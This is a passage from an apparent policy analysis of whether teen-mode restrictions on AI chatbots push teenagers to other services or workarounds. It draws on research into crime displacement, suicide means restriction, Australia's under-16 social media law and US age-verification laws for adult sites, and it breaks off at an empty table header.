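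Both effects rely on mistaken beliefs, some of which teenagers can correct more easily than others. A child who wants to know whether a bus has a camera has to damage a seat and risk getting caught, but a teenager can find out whether a chatbot writes romance by sending one message, without penalty if it refuses. Content limits will therefore probably discourage teenagers only weakly and briefly. Parental alerts could deter them for longer, because the only way to test an alert is to risk setting it off. But a teenager who sends a worrying message and hears nothing from her parents will learn that alerts can fail.

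Companies could try to prolong the uncertainty by keeping quiet about how their alerts work. The European Crime Prevention Network similarly recommends publicising cameras without naming every location. Clarke and Weisburd acknowledge that bluffs such as dummy cameras can give the public a false sense of security. A parent who overestimates an alert system could stop watching for signs of distress.

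### Where the comparison with crime breaks down

The theory may be relevant to teenagers who use chatbots even though they are not offenders, because people can weigh effort and reward whether or not they are breaking a law. Hesseling opens his review with Barr and Pease's observation that criminologists had analysed suicide more intensively for displacement than any other behaviour, and that suicide is not a crime.

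The more important difference between teen mode and crime prevention is that teen mode doesn't punish users. Rossmo and Summers recorded 131 cases in which offenders explained why a measure had made them stop, and in 126 of these the reason was fear that someone would catch or identify them. Extra effort or a smaller reward seemed more likely to make them switch. Many of the measures in the study, such as patrols and cameras, work by raising the risk of arrest, so we would expect most offenders to cite that fear. The offenders were also unusually persistent, and many stole to pay for drugs. A bored 15-year-old might give up over an inconvenience that would hardly slow these offenders down. Still, the finding is a reason not to expect teen mode to work like a police patrol. Teen mode mainly reduces what one chatbot offers and adds some effort, and only parental alerts add anything like a risk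 of getting caught.

The same study supports a different prediction, that people may stop once enough options are blocked, even without the threat of punishment. The researchers described a blocked crime and asked each offender what they would do next. They then removed that option and asked again, until the offender chose to stop. Only 14% of the first answers were to stop, but most offenders eventually gave up, and some described being "worn down" by the hassle. A restriction on one chatbot may therefore achieve little by itself, but more if other chatbots have similar restrictions.

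Crime prevention usually protects someone other than the offender, but the person at risk from a chatbot is often its user. A better lock still protects a house if the burglar goes next door. Teen mode protects Leah only while she uses it, and she is still at risk if she leaves. The distinction between benign and malign displacement therefore matters even more for chatbots, because a company can't count a safer service as a gain for teenagers who have stopped using it.

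Less chatbot use isn't always a benefit, because the user is the one at risk. Preventing a burglary protects other people, but a girl who believes that every chatbot reports to parents may hide a crisis from all of them and tell nobody else either. This would still be deterrence in Clarke and Weisburd's sense, but it might do harm. But Leah may have mixed feelings about her habit, as burglars seldom do about burglary. If she already thinks she stays up too late, she may welcome a limit and not look for a replacement.

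Distance greatly limits displacement in crime but has almost no effect on switching between chatbots. According to the European Crime Prevention Network's guide, displacement requires that demand persist despite obstacles and that offenders can move easily. A burglar who leaves a familiar neighbourhood needs transport and time to learn which houses are worth entering, whereas a teenager can open another chatbot in seconds. Since nearly all teenagers can switch easily, the amount of switching depends mostly on how much they want what they lost and how well the alternative supplies it. Familiarity should still matter. Hesseling found general agreement that offenders are most likely to switch to targets they already know, and teenagers will probably try the chatbots on their phones, or those their friends use, before searching for an obscure one.

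Another difference from car park theft is that companies can advertise to teenagers who have lost a chatbot, as some developers did after Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors. In Leah's case, a rival might offer a character much like her old one, which would raise the app's worth from 7 to 9, and a one-tap sign-up, which would cut the effort from 3 to 1. After subtracting all the drawbacks, the app would be worth 6 instead of 2, and she would choose it over texting a friend.

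Drug markets are a closer comparison than burglary because sellers profit from staying within reach, so buyers don't have to do all the searching. Hesseling describes a study of dealers on two Amsterdam streets who responded to police pressure by sharing information over the radio, changing their locations and hours, and disguising themselves. Several researchers have found drug dealing extremely prone to displacement. Predictions based on burglary therefore probably understate how many teenagers switch to companion chatbots.

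## What studies of crime and suicide prevention found

Criminologists have checked these theories against real prevention projects, and in most cases crime did not simply move elsewhere. In the best-known review, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) started with more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing a place or product so that a crime becomes harder, riskier or less rewarding. Of these, 102 gave some information about whether crime had moved (displacement) or benefits had spread (diffusion of benefits). Many evaluations checked more than one form of displacement, so the 102 yielded 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of these observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

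### Why a count doesn't give a size

The 26% is the share of observations that found displacement, not the share of prevented crimes that happened somewhere else. Suppose better street lighting prevents 200 thefts in one town, but 10 of them happen on nearby streets instead. In another town, new locks prevent 20 burglaries, but 18 happen elsewhere. Each project counts as one observation of displacement, although the lighting lost 5% of its benefit and the locks lost 90%.

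The observations also varied in quality. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers independently recorded whether each one was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, but many of the evaluations were too weakly designed to give a confident answer. An evaluation that looked carefully and found neither effect counts the same as one that had too little data to detect either.

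Only 13 of the evaluations had enough data to compare the change in crime in nearby areas with the change in the treated area, using a separate control area to account for general trends. In these, when crime moved nearby, the increase was on average smaller than the reduction the project achieved. This is better evidence than the count because it is based on amounts of crime, but it comes from an eighth of the evaluations and covers only movement to nearby places.

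Nearby places also dominate the full count, as the figures in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* show.

| What might change | Observations | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Evaluators looked for a change of place far more often than for a change of method or time, because police already record where crimes happen and can easily compare one street with the next. The even balance between displacement and diffusion in the overall results depends on these observations of place. Across the other four forms combined, displacement appeared in 28% of observations and diffusion in 17%.

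Only 31 observations concerned the timing of crimes, and evaluators probably checked for a change of hours mainly where they already suspected one, so we shouldn't conclude that criminals change their hours more readily than their location. Critics reasonably argue that researchers miss the displacement they don't look for. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing accepts that some displacement may be undetectable, because offenders can move to a district whose data the evaluator can't get, or switch to an offence that victims rarely report.

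Researchers have sometimes looked thoroughly for displacement and found little. After Swedish banks tightened identity checks, cheque fraud fell sharply, with no sign of an increase in a range of other crimes the fraudsters might have taken up. In Britain, Kate Bowers and two colleagues found that gates across the alleys behind houses led more burglars to come in through the front, though not immediately. Despite this displacement, burglary in the area fell substantially.

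### Pooled results from policing

A meta-analysis avoids some of the problems of counting by combining the effect sizes measured in several studies. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) pooled 16 studies of policing focused on small areas, for example through extra patrols or crackdowns on drug dealing. Crime fell significantly in the targeted areas. In the surrounding areas, the average change was a decrease that was not statistically significant.

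Benefits were more likely to spread in the studies that assigned police to places at random, which is the strongest design. This suggests that the reassuring result did not come from poor study designs.

Crime may also have moved further than the evaluators looked. A 2014 meta-analysis of 20 studies helps address this because it covered measures applied to larger areas, such as whole neighbourhoods. If a thief moves three streets away but stays in the treated neighbourhood, the theft still counts in its total. Crime fell significantly in the treated areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion around them. But the reviews on this subject share some of their studies, so their agreement is weaker support than it might appear.

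A good deal of displacement can also occur without a statistically significant increase in crime nearby. Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 burglaries a year and extra patrols cut that by 30, but 15 of those 30 move to the surrounding streets, which normally have 600. That is an increase of only 2.5% in the surrounding streets, where chance alone could easily move the yearly count by 25 in either direction. The evaluator would see a clear fall in the neighbourhood and no significant change around it, even though half of the burglaries had just moved. Even if all 30 had moved, the increase would be hard to distinguish from chance.

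Pooling studies makes such increases easier to detect. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) report in *Place-based interventions at scale* that a typical study of "hot spots" policing, which concentrates patrols on the streets with the most crime, has fewer than 30 hot spots in each group it compares. But they argue that even the combined studies can't rule out large increases in crime on nearby streets.

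### Jersey City: a study built to find displacement

In Jersey City, New Jersey, researchers arranged a police crackdown so that they could see where crime went. In *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, Weisburd (2010) describes this as the first attempt the team knew of to study displacement as a primary outcome. Most evaluators set out to learn whether a project worked and look for displacement afterwards.

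The researchers chose one area with street prostitution and another with drug dealing and violent crime. In each, police cracked down on a small target area. The researchers marked out two catchment areas around each target, one next to it and one further out, where displaced offenders seemed most likely to appear. Police added no enforcement in the catchment areas. Trained observers recorded street activity in more than 6,000 sessions of 20 minutes each (U.S. Department of Justice, 2014). The team also recorded physical traces such as discarded drug equipment, interviewed people police had arrested, and hired an ethnographer to spend time with the women who worked in the prostitution area.

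Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2004) report in *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* that visible prostitution and drug activity fell steeply in the target areas. They also fell significantly in both surrounding catchment areas, where policing hadn't changed. Crime was falling across the city too, but by less than in the target areas. Offenders didn't know where the crackdown ended, and many were wrong about its hours, so they may well have assumed that the next block was risky too.

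The interviews help explain why so few people moved. Many offenders lived close to where they worked and had regular customers there. Dealers feared violence if they set up on someone else's territory. One said, "That's how people get themselves killed." Only 3 of the 31 people arrested for prostitution and 6 of the 51 arrested for drug offences said they had moved.

Six of the 31 women and 13 of the 51 had changed their methods, about twice as many as had moved. Some stopped waiting on the street and had clients phone for appointments. Others worked late at night or early in the morning, when they thought the police would be gone. The street observations could not have detected the phone appointments, so an evaluation based on those observations alone would have counted each woman who switched to the phone as a success.

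These interviews probably underestimate how many people moved. The sample included only people arrested inside the target areas, so offenders who had left for good had little chance of being included. The ethnographer, who didn't depend on arrests, found more examples of people moving and of people changing their methods. Drug equipment and other debris also increased for a time in the outer catchment area of the prostitution site, which suggests that some activity moved there.

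But changing methods seems to have made offending harder. A woman who has to arrange each meeting by phone will probably see fewer clients than one who waits on a busy corner. The ethnographer also found that a fair number of women had stopped altogether. The crackdown therefore probably reduced total offending, although Weisburd and colleagues concluded that most offenders looked for ways to carry on in the same area.

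### Bogotá: signs of displaced property crime

The main evidence on the other side comes from an experiment that researchers and the city of Bogotá, Colombia, ran in 2016 on 1,919 streets with moderate to high crime. They randomly chose 756 streets for extra police patrols and 201 for better municipal services such as street lighting and rubbish collection, and 75 streets got both. For eight months, police added 77 minutes a day to the usual 92 on the streets chosen for patrols. The city hired no new officers for the extra patrols.

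The researchers also tracked crime on almost 78,000 other streets within 250 metres of those in the experiment. Most earlier studies had looked only one or two blocks away (about 100 to 150 metres).

Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, found no meaningful or statistically significant reduction in crime overall. Crime seemed to fall modestly on the treated streets, but crime nearby, especially property crime, seemed to rise. They could rule out a total reduction of more than 2%.

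The best estimate in their 2019 working paper was that the extra patrols and services prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, but that the city as a whole had about 800 more reported crimes than it would otherwise have had. This implies about 900 additional crimes on nearby streets, or roughly one for every 80 or 90 streets over eight months. A study of 30 hot spots and a few blocks around each would have been too small to detect that increase.

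These estimates are too uncertain to establish that crime moved, because the range of plausible values for the total change includes zero. They also show nine more crimes nearby for each one prevented, and displaced crimes should not outnumber prevented crimes unless offenders become more active after they move. So either the patrols prevented more than 100 crimes or chance inflated the increase nearby. J-PAL's *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia*, a summary by a research network that promotes policy experiments, states that most crime appears to have moved to nearby streets, which is more than the estimates can support. The experiment gives good evidence that the total benefit was small, but weaker evidence that displacement was the reason.

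Bogotá also differed from the projects in which police greatly reduced crime. Many of its streets had only moderate crime, and patrols there just spent more time on their ordinary duties. In Jersey City, the crackdown was intense enough that offenders complained about it in interviews. If a measure hardly changes behaviour on the treated streets, we can't learn much from it about where blocked behaviour goes.

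Across treated and nearby streets combined, reported property crimes rose by about 990 and violent crimes fell by about 177. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that this is because the motive for property crime lasts longer. Someone who wants to steal a phone will still want to after the patrol has passed, but two men whom a patrol keeps from fighting may not fight the next day. The mayor's office estimated that 81% of the city's homicides in 2015 had started as fights.

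Results from India and Mexico fit this explanation. When Indian police set up checkpoints for drunk drivers, the drivers took other roads. Drug traffickers in Mexico moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased. The drivers still needed to get home and the traffickers still had shipments to deliver, so both had a reason to find a way around the obstacle.

### Restricting the means of suicide

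Many people expect displacement to be strongest in suicide because they assume that a person who wants to die will find another way. Researchers can test this when a country makes one common means of suicide less available or less dangerous.

In the classic case, suppliers in England and Wales gradually made household gas non-toxic during the 1960s and early 1970s, for reasons unrelated to suicide. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that gas accounted for 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none by 1975. Over the same years, total annual suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries.

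These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people switched to another method. Forty per cent of 5,714 is about 2,290 gas suicides in 1963, which leaves about 3,430 by all other means. By 1975, other means accounted for nearly all of the 3,693 deaths, an increase of about 260. Even if all of these additional deaths were of people who would once have used gas, they would equal only about one in nine of the 1963 gas suicides. The true share may be lower, because suicide was rising in other countries where the gas supply had no such effect. It could be higher if suicide by other means would otherwise have fallen.

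Although total suicides fell in England and Wales, *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* notes that deaths by one other method rose there, most clearly among women and younger men. In a follow-up, Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, found that making gas safe had smaller effects on the overall suicide rates of Scotland and the Netherlands. They thought an unrelated rise in suicide had hidden the benefit in those countries, but they couldn't rule out that people had switched to other methods.

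More recent research has mostly supported the British result. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, found that restrictions on a range of substances were associated with fewer suicides, and that other equally lethal methods did not replace the restricted ones. Where other methods did increase, the increase tended to be partial, limited to one subgroup or slow to develop. However, according to the review, long-term trends in other methods may explain many of the cases in which researchers saw no switching.

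Researchers have also studied whether interventions at public places where many suicides had occurred reduce deaths or move them elsewhere. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) found 17 studies that also counted deaths at other sites. After physical restrictions alone, suicides at the restricted sites fell by 91%. The table shows the change at other sites as a ratio, where 1 means no change, with the range of values compatible with the data.

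| Where the deaths occurred | Rate after restriction compared with before | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted sites | 0.09 | 0.04–0.21 |
| Nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72–1.38 |
| Other sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.76–1.29 |
| Other sites of a different or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90–1.58 |
| All sites, same method | 0.77 | 0.65–0.92 |

The best estimates for sites of the same type show almost no displacement, but the ranges are wide enough to include an increase of more than a third at nearby sites. For sites of a different or unspecified type, the best estimate is a 19% increase, which could be due to chance. The last row is the most useful because it includes deaths that moved to another site. Total suicides by the same method fell by 23%, and the smallest fall in the range is 8%.

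A 2013 analysis by some of the same researchers had found displacement when it pooled six studies with data on other sites. As quoted in the systematic review of restricted substances, it found that deaths fell by 86% at restricted sites and rose by 44% elsewhere, a net fall of 28%. Those percentages would fit a city where 55 of every 100 such deaths had occurred at the restricted sites. Deaths there would fall by about 47 and deaths elsewhere would rise by about 20, so the rise would offset about two-fifths of the fall and 27 fewer people would die. Both analyses found a net benefit, but the estimate for other sites changed a great deal once researchers had more studies.

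This literature has serious weaknesses. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, examined 20 systematic reviews and rated 12 critically low in quality. Fourteen of the 20 looked at whether people moved to another site or method. Reviews of public sites drew repeatedly on the same few places. *Systematic review of the impact of interventions changing access to lethal means* (2025) reports that there are no good randomised trials, and data on whole populations can't show what any one person would have done.

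Suicide researchers have a major advantage over criminologists because countries register deaths whatever the method. If someone switches methods and dies, the death still counts in the national total, so researchers can measure the net effect without tracking what people did instead. No register records the harm teenagers suffer through chatbots, and much of that harm is less clear-cut than a death.

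### What carries over to chatbots

The research gives good reason to reject the claim that blocked behaviour always comes back in full. Even people with strong motives often stopped, and where behaviour did move, the harm it caused elsewhere was usually smaller than the harm prevented. Anyone who claims that restricted teenagers will all find another chatbot therefore needs evidence about teenagers. But percentages from criminology don't measure how likely Leah is to switch. Guerette and Bowers's 26%, for example, is the share of observations in which displacement appeared.

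Offenders in Jersey City stayed where they were because they feared rivals and because learning a new area took effort. Neither reason would stop a minor from switching to another chatbot. The finding that crime seldom moves to nearby places therefore applies least well to chatbots, although it has the most evidence behind it.

Whether harm moves elsewhere also depends on the supply of alternatives. According to a guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, closing a shop known for selling alcohol to minors probably wouldn't send its young customers to another shop, because most shops refuse minors and teenagers may not know which ones don't. This is a conjecture rather than a finding, but the reasoning is sound. It also implies that the customers would go elsewhere in a town where most shops sell to minors.

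The availability of alternatives also makes the British gas case a poor model for an account-level safeguard. Every household got safe gas, whoever lived there, and nobody could order the toxic kind from another supplier. Teen mode depends on identifying the right users and doesn't change other services. Restrictions at particular places are a closer comparison, and they too seem to have caused little displacement. But some of those places drew people because they were famous, and a student who wants help with an essay has no similar attachment to one chatbot.

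In the Jersey City interviews, about twice as many offenders had changed their methods as had changed their location, even though the study was designed to find changes of location. This suggests that researchers should look for teenagers getting round chatbot safeguards at least as carefully as for switching. Getting round them is probably a bigger problem with chatbots in one respect, because the extra effort doesn't last. The woman who made appointments by phone had to arrange every meeting, which kept reducing her work. A teenager only has to give a false birth year once, when opening an account, and the unrestricted chatbot is then as easy to use as before.

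How long the motive lasts may matter most. Leah's role-play is part of her routine, so if the chatbot refuses tonight, she will probably still want it tomorrow. She is more like the phone thief in Bogotá than the men in a fight, so we should expect a fair amount of displacement. A teenager who asks for dangerous information during a sudden crisis is different. The evidence on suicide suggests that an obstacle at that moment can save a life even when other means exist, because many people don't go on to use them. A refusal could therefore protect her even if another chatbot would have answered.

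## Use that continues on the restricted service

The largest test so far of removing minors' accounts comes from social media. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms such as YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. The law covers only accounts, so a 14-year-old may still watch YouTube without signing in.

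Most Australians aged 10 to 15 were still using the restricted platforms three months after those platforms removed millions of accounts. The platforms removed about 4.7 million in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, a release by eSafety, the country's online-safety regulator. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* puts the number blocked by March more than 300,000 higher. Australia has only about two million people aged 10 to 15, so the platforms removed more than two accounts for each of them.

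### What 803 children did

The regulator eSafety surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 for *Early days, early insights* (2026), shortly before the law took effect and again in March and April. The share who had their own account on a restricted platform that they had used in the past four weeks fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, a drop of about a fifth. The share who had used any restricted platform, with or without an account, fell by only about a twentieth, from 85.9% to 81.5%.

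Because the same children answered both times, the regulator could also follow what each of them did.

| At the first survey | Three months into the rule | Share of all children |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account | Had an account | 37% |
| Had an account | Used the platforms without one | 10% |
| Had an account | Used no restricted platform | 3% |
| Had no account | Had an account | 5% |
| Used the platforms without an account | Did the same | 20% |
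| Used no restricted platform | Did the same | 7% |

The other 18% or so did something else or gave unclear answers. About 13% of children went from having an account to having none, and roughly three-quarters of them carried on without one. The 3% who stopped were about 24 children, some of whom might have stopped anyway.

About a third of the children who had accounts at the start said a platform had shut one down because of the law. Losing one account often made little difference to a child who had several. One parent reported that only Instagram had blocked their son and that his habits had hardly changed.

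The number of removals is also a poor measure of how many children were affected. It probably includes many accounts that nobody was using, whereas the survey counted only accounts on platforms that a child had used in the past month. Meta had removed more than 750,000 accounts from Facebook and Instagram by the end of June, over 500,000 of them in the run-up to the law (Meta, 2026). The later removals could mean that Meta got better at finding old accounts, or that children kept opening new ones.

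### What a platform is worth without an account

Use persisted much more on some platforms than on others. The table's account columns show the share of all children who had both used the platform in the past four weeks and had their own account on it.

| Platform | Account, before | Account, after | Any use, before | Any use, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |
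| TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% | 26.4% | 25.5% |
| Reddit | 3.6% | 3.6% | 6.1% | 9.4% |

The share of children with a TikTok account fell by 6.5 percentage points, but the share using TikTok fell by only 1.2. On Snapchat, the share with an account fell by 5.3 points and the share using it by 3.6, the only statistically significant fall in use on any platform. Snapchat use probably fell more because people mainly use it to message friends, which requires an account, while anyone can watch videos on TikTok and YouTube without one. Reddit gained young users, but the share with an account didn't change, so the growth came from children who read it without one.

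The regulator considers use without an account less risky than use with one. According to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions*, the law targets the "pressures and risks" that platforms' design features create for children while they are logged in. A child in the survey complained, "Now I can only view as a guest, which is limited." The usage figures also don't distinguish between a child who watched one video in four weeks and one who watched for hours every day. Risk could therefore have fallen more than use did.

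There is little sign so far that the rule has helped children. About 61% used social media at least daily before it and about 58% after, which eSafety treats as very little change. Sleep quality, self-esteem, wellbeing and psychological distress didn't change either. But averages over all 803 children could easily hide a benefit to the 13% who lost every account. If each of them had gained 5 points on a 100-point wellbeing scale, the overall average would have risen by about 0.65 points, which a survey of this size would probably not detect.

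### Why children still had accounts

The regulator asked the children who still had accounts to explain why. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Share of children who still had an account |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account gave their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The platform's age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
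| A parent helped them get round the restriction | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after the platform closed the old one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% |

Half of these children had at least one account that no platform had ever questioned, so they could keep it without evading a check. Some of those with a false age had probably entered it years earlier, because most of the platforms already had a minimum age of 13. The regulator concluded that children kept accounts mainly because the platforms checked ages poorly, rather than because the children were clever at evading the checks.

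Few children needed a VPN or a second account, so the low figures for both don't show that children are unwilling to use them. What children did after a platform closed their account is a better guide. By the survey's figures, about 156 children had an account shut down and about 30 opened a new one afterwards, or roughly one in five. This is a rough estimate because the two questions went to slightly different groups. It may also be too low for a stricter system, since many of the 156 still had accounts on other platforms and so had less reason to open a new one.

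Some platforms made their own age checks easy to beat. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* reports that platforms prompted children who had already given an age under 16 to take an age check, and let them repeat it until it put them at 16 or over. If a face scan wrongly passed a 14-year-old one time in five, and each attempt were independent, the child would have about a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The real chance would be lower because scans of the same face tend to give the same result, though changing the lighting or putting on make-up between attempts could raise it.

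### Results from other researchers

Independent studies found much the same. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 16 for about three months after the law took effect. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts.

Among users aged 12 and 13, 29% had used someone else's account, compared with 9% of those aged 14 and 15. Fake accounts were about equally common in the two groups, at 15% and 19%, and only 2% to 3% had used a VPN or proxy server. A borrowed account may be worse than the one it replaces, because a 12-year-old on a parent's account sees whatever the platform shows adults.

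The study's main analysis compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over it. Because they are nearly the same age, a sudden difference in their use could be an effect of the law. Barnes and colleagues found no clear difference, but for daily use they had only 49 adolescents on one side of the cutoff and 38 on the other. The estimated difference was about 5 percentage points, and the data were compatible with anything from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. This analysis is therefore too imprecise to support news reports that the ban had "little impact".

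The law may have had a modest effect, judging by the study's simpler figures. Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. If the younger group's use would otherwise have risen as much as the older group's, the law reduced it by 18 percentage points. But when the researchers asked about restricted platforms, daily use fell in both groups, from 77% to 65% in the younger and from 89% to 85% in the older, which implies a reduction of only 8 points. The older group had 100 adolescents, so chance could account for much of either reduction.

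Results from later in the year don't suggest that the law has begun to work much better. Six months after it took effect, 78% of under-16s in a survey by the market-research company Pureprofile still used restricted platforms. Only 31% of children said a platform had scanned their face, and about half of those had passed as over 16 (*Australia's Under-16s Social Media Ban*, 2026). Parents helped the children answer, which may have made some less candid.

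A study in *JAMA Pediatrics* surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that 57 had lost an account and 105 had kept or created one. These numbers add up to 162, so at least 26 of the 57 who lost an account (46%) also kept another or created a new one. The 2026 group's daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024, though use may have changed for other reasons in the nearly two years between the earlier survey and the start of the law.

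### Where some of the activity went

Some children also used other services more. In the regulator's survey, use of Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8% and use of BeReal, a photo-sharing app, rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. Neither was on the regulator's list of restricted platforms. Daily use of messaging services rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and daily online gaming rose from 26.4% to 29.0%.

We can't tell how much of this was displacement. The first survey took place around the end of the Australian school year and the second during term, when children may have more to message each other about. Girls used messaging services more often but didn't use social media less often, so the extra messaging doesn't seem to have replaced social media for them. One parent did describe a clear case of switching. Before the law began, their daughter swapped phone numbers with her friends and set up a WhatsApp group.

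Children did not turn to AI chatbots in noticeable numbers. The regulator found no significant change in how often they used chatbots, assistants or companions. Barnes and colleagues found that 23% to 40% of adolescents, depending on age group, thought they had spent less time with AI companions since the law began, while 8% to 12% thought they had spent more. These findings are mildly reassuring about the worry that limits on social media push children towards chatbots, but most children never lost social media and so had little reason to look for a substitute.

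Parents also became less aware of their children's social media use. Among parents whose children had used social media in the past four weeks, the share who didn't know rose from 23.3% to 33.3% overall, and from 35.4% to 49.1% for children aged 10 to 12. Some children may have started to hide their use, and one parent wrote that their child had gone back to the apps "sneakily behind our backs". Other parents may have assumed that the law had worked. A child who runs into trouble online is less likely to get help from a parent who thinks the child isn't using social media, so a safeguard can increase harm even if nobody switches to another service.

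### Weak enforcement or determined children

These results have two competing explanations. Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, blames the companies. "Big tech is failing to obey the laws", she said in March, according to CP24's *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* (2026). Barnes and colleagues also raise the other possibility, that social media is so habitual and so important to friendships that an age limit has little effect.

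The regulator's evidence mostly supports the minister. The regulator has an interest in blaming the platforms because it enforces the law it is evaluating, but half of the children with accounts told it that a platform had never checked their age, and academics from Stanford University and elsewhere reviewed its report. The survey can't show how much of the change the law caused, because the law covered every child under 16 at once, leaving no comparable group that was exempt. Some of the changes could be due to the season, children growing older or months of news coverage.

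Better enforcement of the same law would probably still leave most children on the platforms. If the platforms had closed every account held by the 52% of children who had one, and these children had then behaved like the 13% who did lose all their accounts, use would have fallen from 86% to about 74%.

That estimate could be too pessimistic, because a platform is less appealing once friends have left it. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media had already fallen from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer believed those without it were missing out. If all the accounts had disappeared, these beliefs might have changed much more, and children who now watch without an account might have lost interest.

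### Borrowed identities in Chinese gaming

China has gone further than Australia by tying game accounts to official identities. In 2019 it required players to register under their real names and limited people under 18 to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. In 2021 it cut this to one hour a day, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. A child can still play on an account registered to a parent or grandparent.

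In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common after the 2019 limit. The games recorded the hours, so the results didn't rely on players' own reports. But the data didn't show which players were minors. If minors were a small share of heavy players, their play could have fallen considerably without much effect on the total. The study is therefore evidence against a large overall reduction in heavy gaming, but it can't show how many children borrowed an adult's identity.

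### Chatbots without an account, or with a new one

Teenagers can get around chatbot safeguards in the same ways. ChatGPT and Gemini both answer people who haven't signed in. For a chemistry question, this works nearly as well as using an account, much as signed-out YouTube does for someone who only wants to watch. Leah's role-play is more like Snapchat. It depends on a character who remembers earlier nights, so she would lose most of what she values if she signed out. We should therefore expect teenagers to switch to signed-out use more often for homework help than for companionship.

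A crisis is the dangerous exception, because a girl who wants to ask about hurting herself doesn't need the chatbot to remember her, so she has less reason to stay signed in. If she knows her account is linked to her mother's, she can sign out first. The company can limit what all signed-out visitors get, but it can't alert the parent of someone it doesn't recognise.

Starting again with a new account is easier on a chatbot than on social media. On Instagram a teenager has to find her friends and followers again, whereas on ChatGPT she loses only her old conversations and settings. Age prediction also has little history to go on with a new account, and in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test a week of childlike questions did not move new accounts to teen mode. Unless the company recognises her phone or email address, a teenager could open a new account each time the old one moved to teen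 mode. The Australian figure of one in five may therefore be too low for teenagers who badly want the adult version.

Borrowed accounts could be the hardest to detect. If Leah's brother has verified his age and lets her use his login, the account won't move to teen mode however many school chemistry questions she asks, because OpenAI no longer predicts the age of its user. Anthropic's rule that everyone must register prevents signed-out use but not borrowed logins.

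Teen mode gives teenagers less reason to try any of these methods than the Australian law does. They keep their accounts and can still use them for most purposes, so a student who only wants help with homework has little to gain from entering a false birth year. Those who get around teen mode are more likely to want what it blocks, and they may include many of the teenagers it was meant to protect.

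## Use that moves to services without the restriction

The best measurements of how much blocked use moves to other services come from adult websites. Since 2023, 25 US states have begun requiring pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults, for example with a government identity document. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, blocked everyone in nearly all of those states. Its main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open. A Pornhub user in a blocked state could use a VPN, switch to a rival or stop.

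### Where 100 hours of use went

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, analysed browsing records from 2022 to 2024 for about 550,000 computers and phones whose owners had agreed to let the market-research company Comscore track them. Comscore records where each owner lives, so a Texas resident's visit counts as Texan even if a VPN makes it appear to come from New York.

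The researchers compared devices in states where Pornhub had closed with those in states where it was still open, from 16 weeks before each closure to eight weeks after. Before the closures, time spent on Pornhub followed similar trends in both groups, so the closures are the most likely cause of the later differences.

Of every 100 hours people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. About 30 continued on the restricted sites, which the researchers attribute to VPNs. Another 10 moved to unrestricted sites, and 10 stopped.

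The laws therefore reduced total time on these sites by about 10%, which is the better measure of what they achieved. The figure is low partly because only 50 of the 100 hours were ever restricted. About a fifth of those restricted hours stopped, and that fraction is more useful for understanding how people respond when a site they use closes to them.

The VPN figure is the least certain of the four, because Comscore doesn't record whether a device is using a VPN. Brown and colleagues counted all remaining time on complying sites as use that got around the block. They estimated where that time was spent, in minutes per device per week.

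| Top 25 adult sites | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
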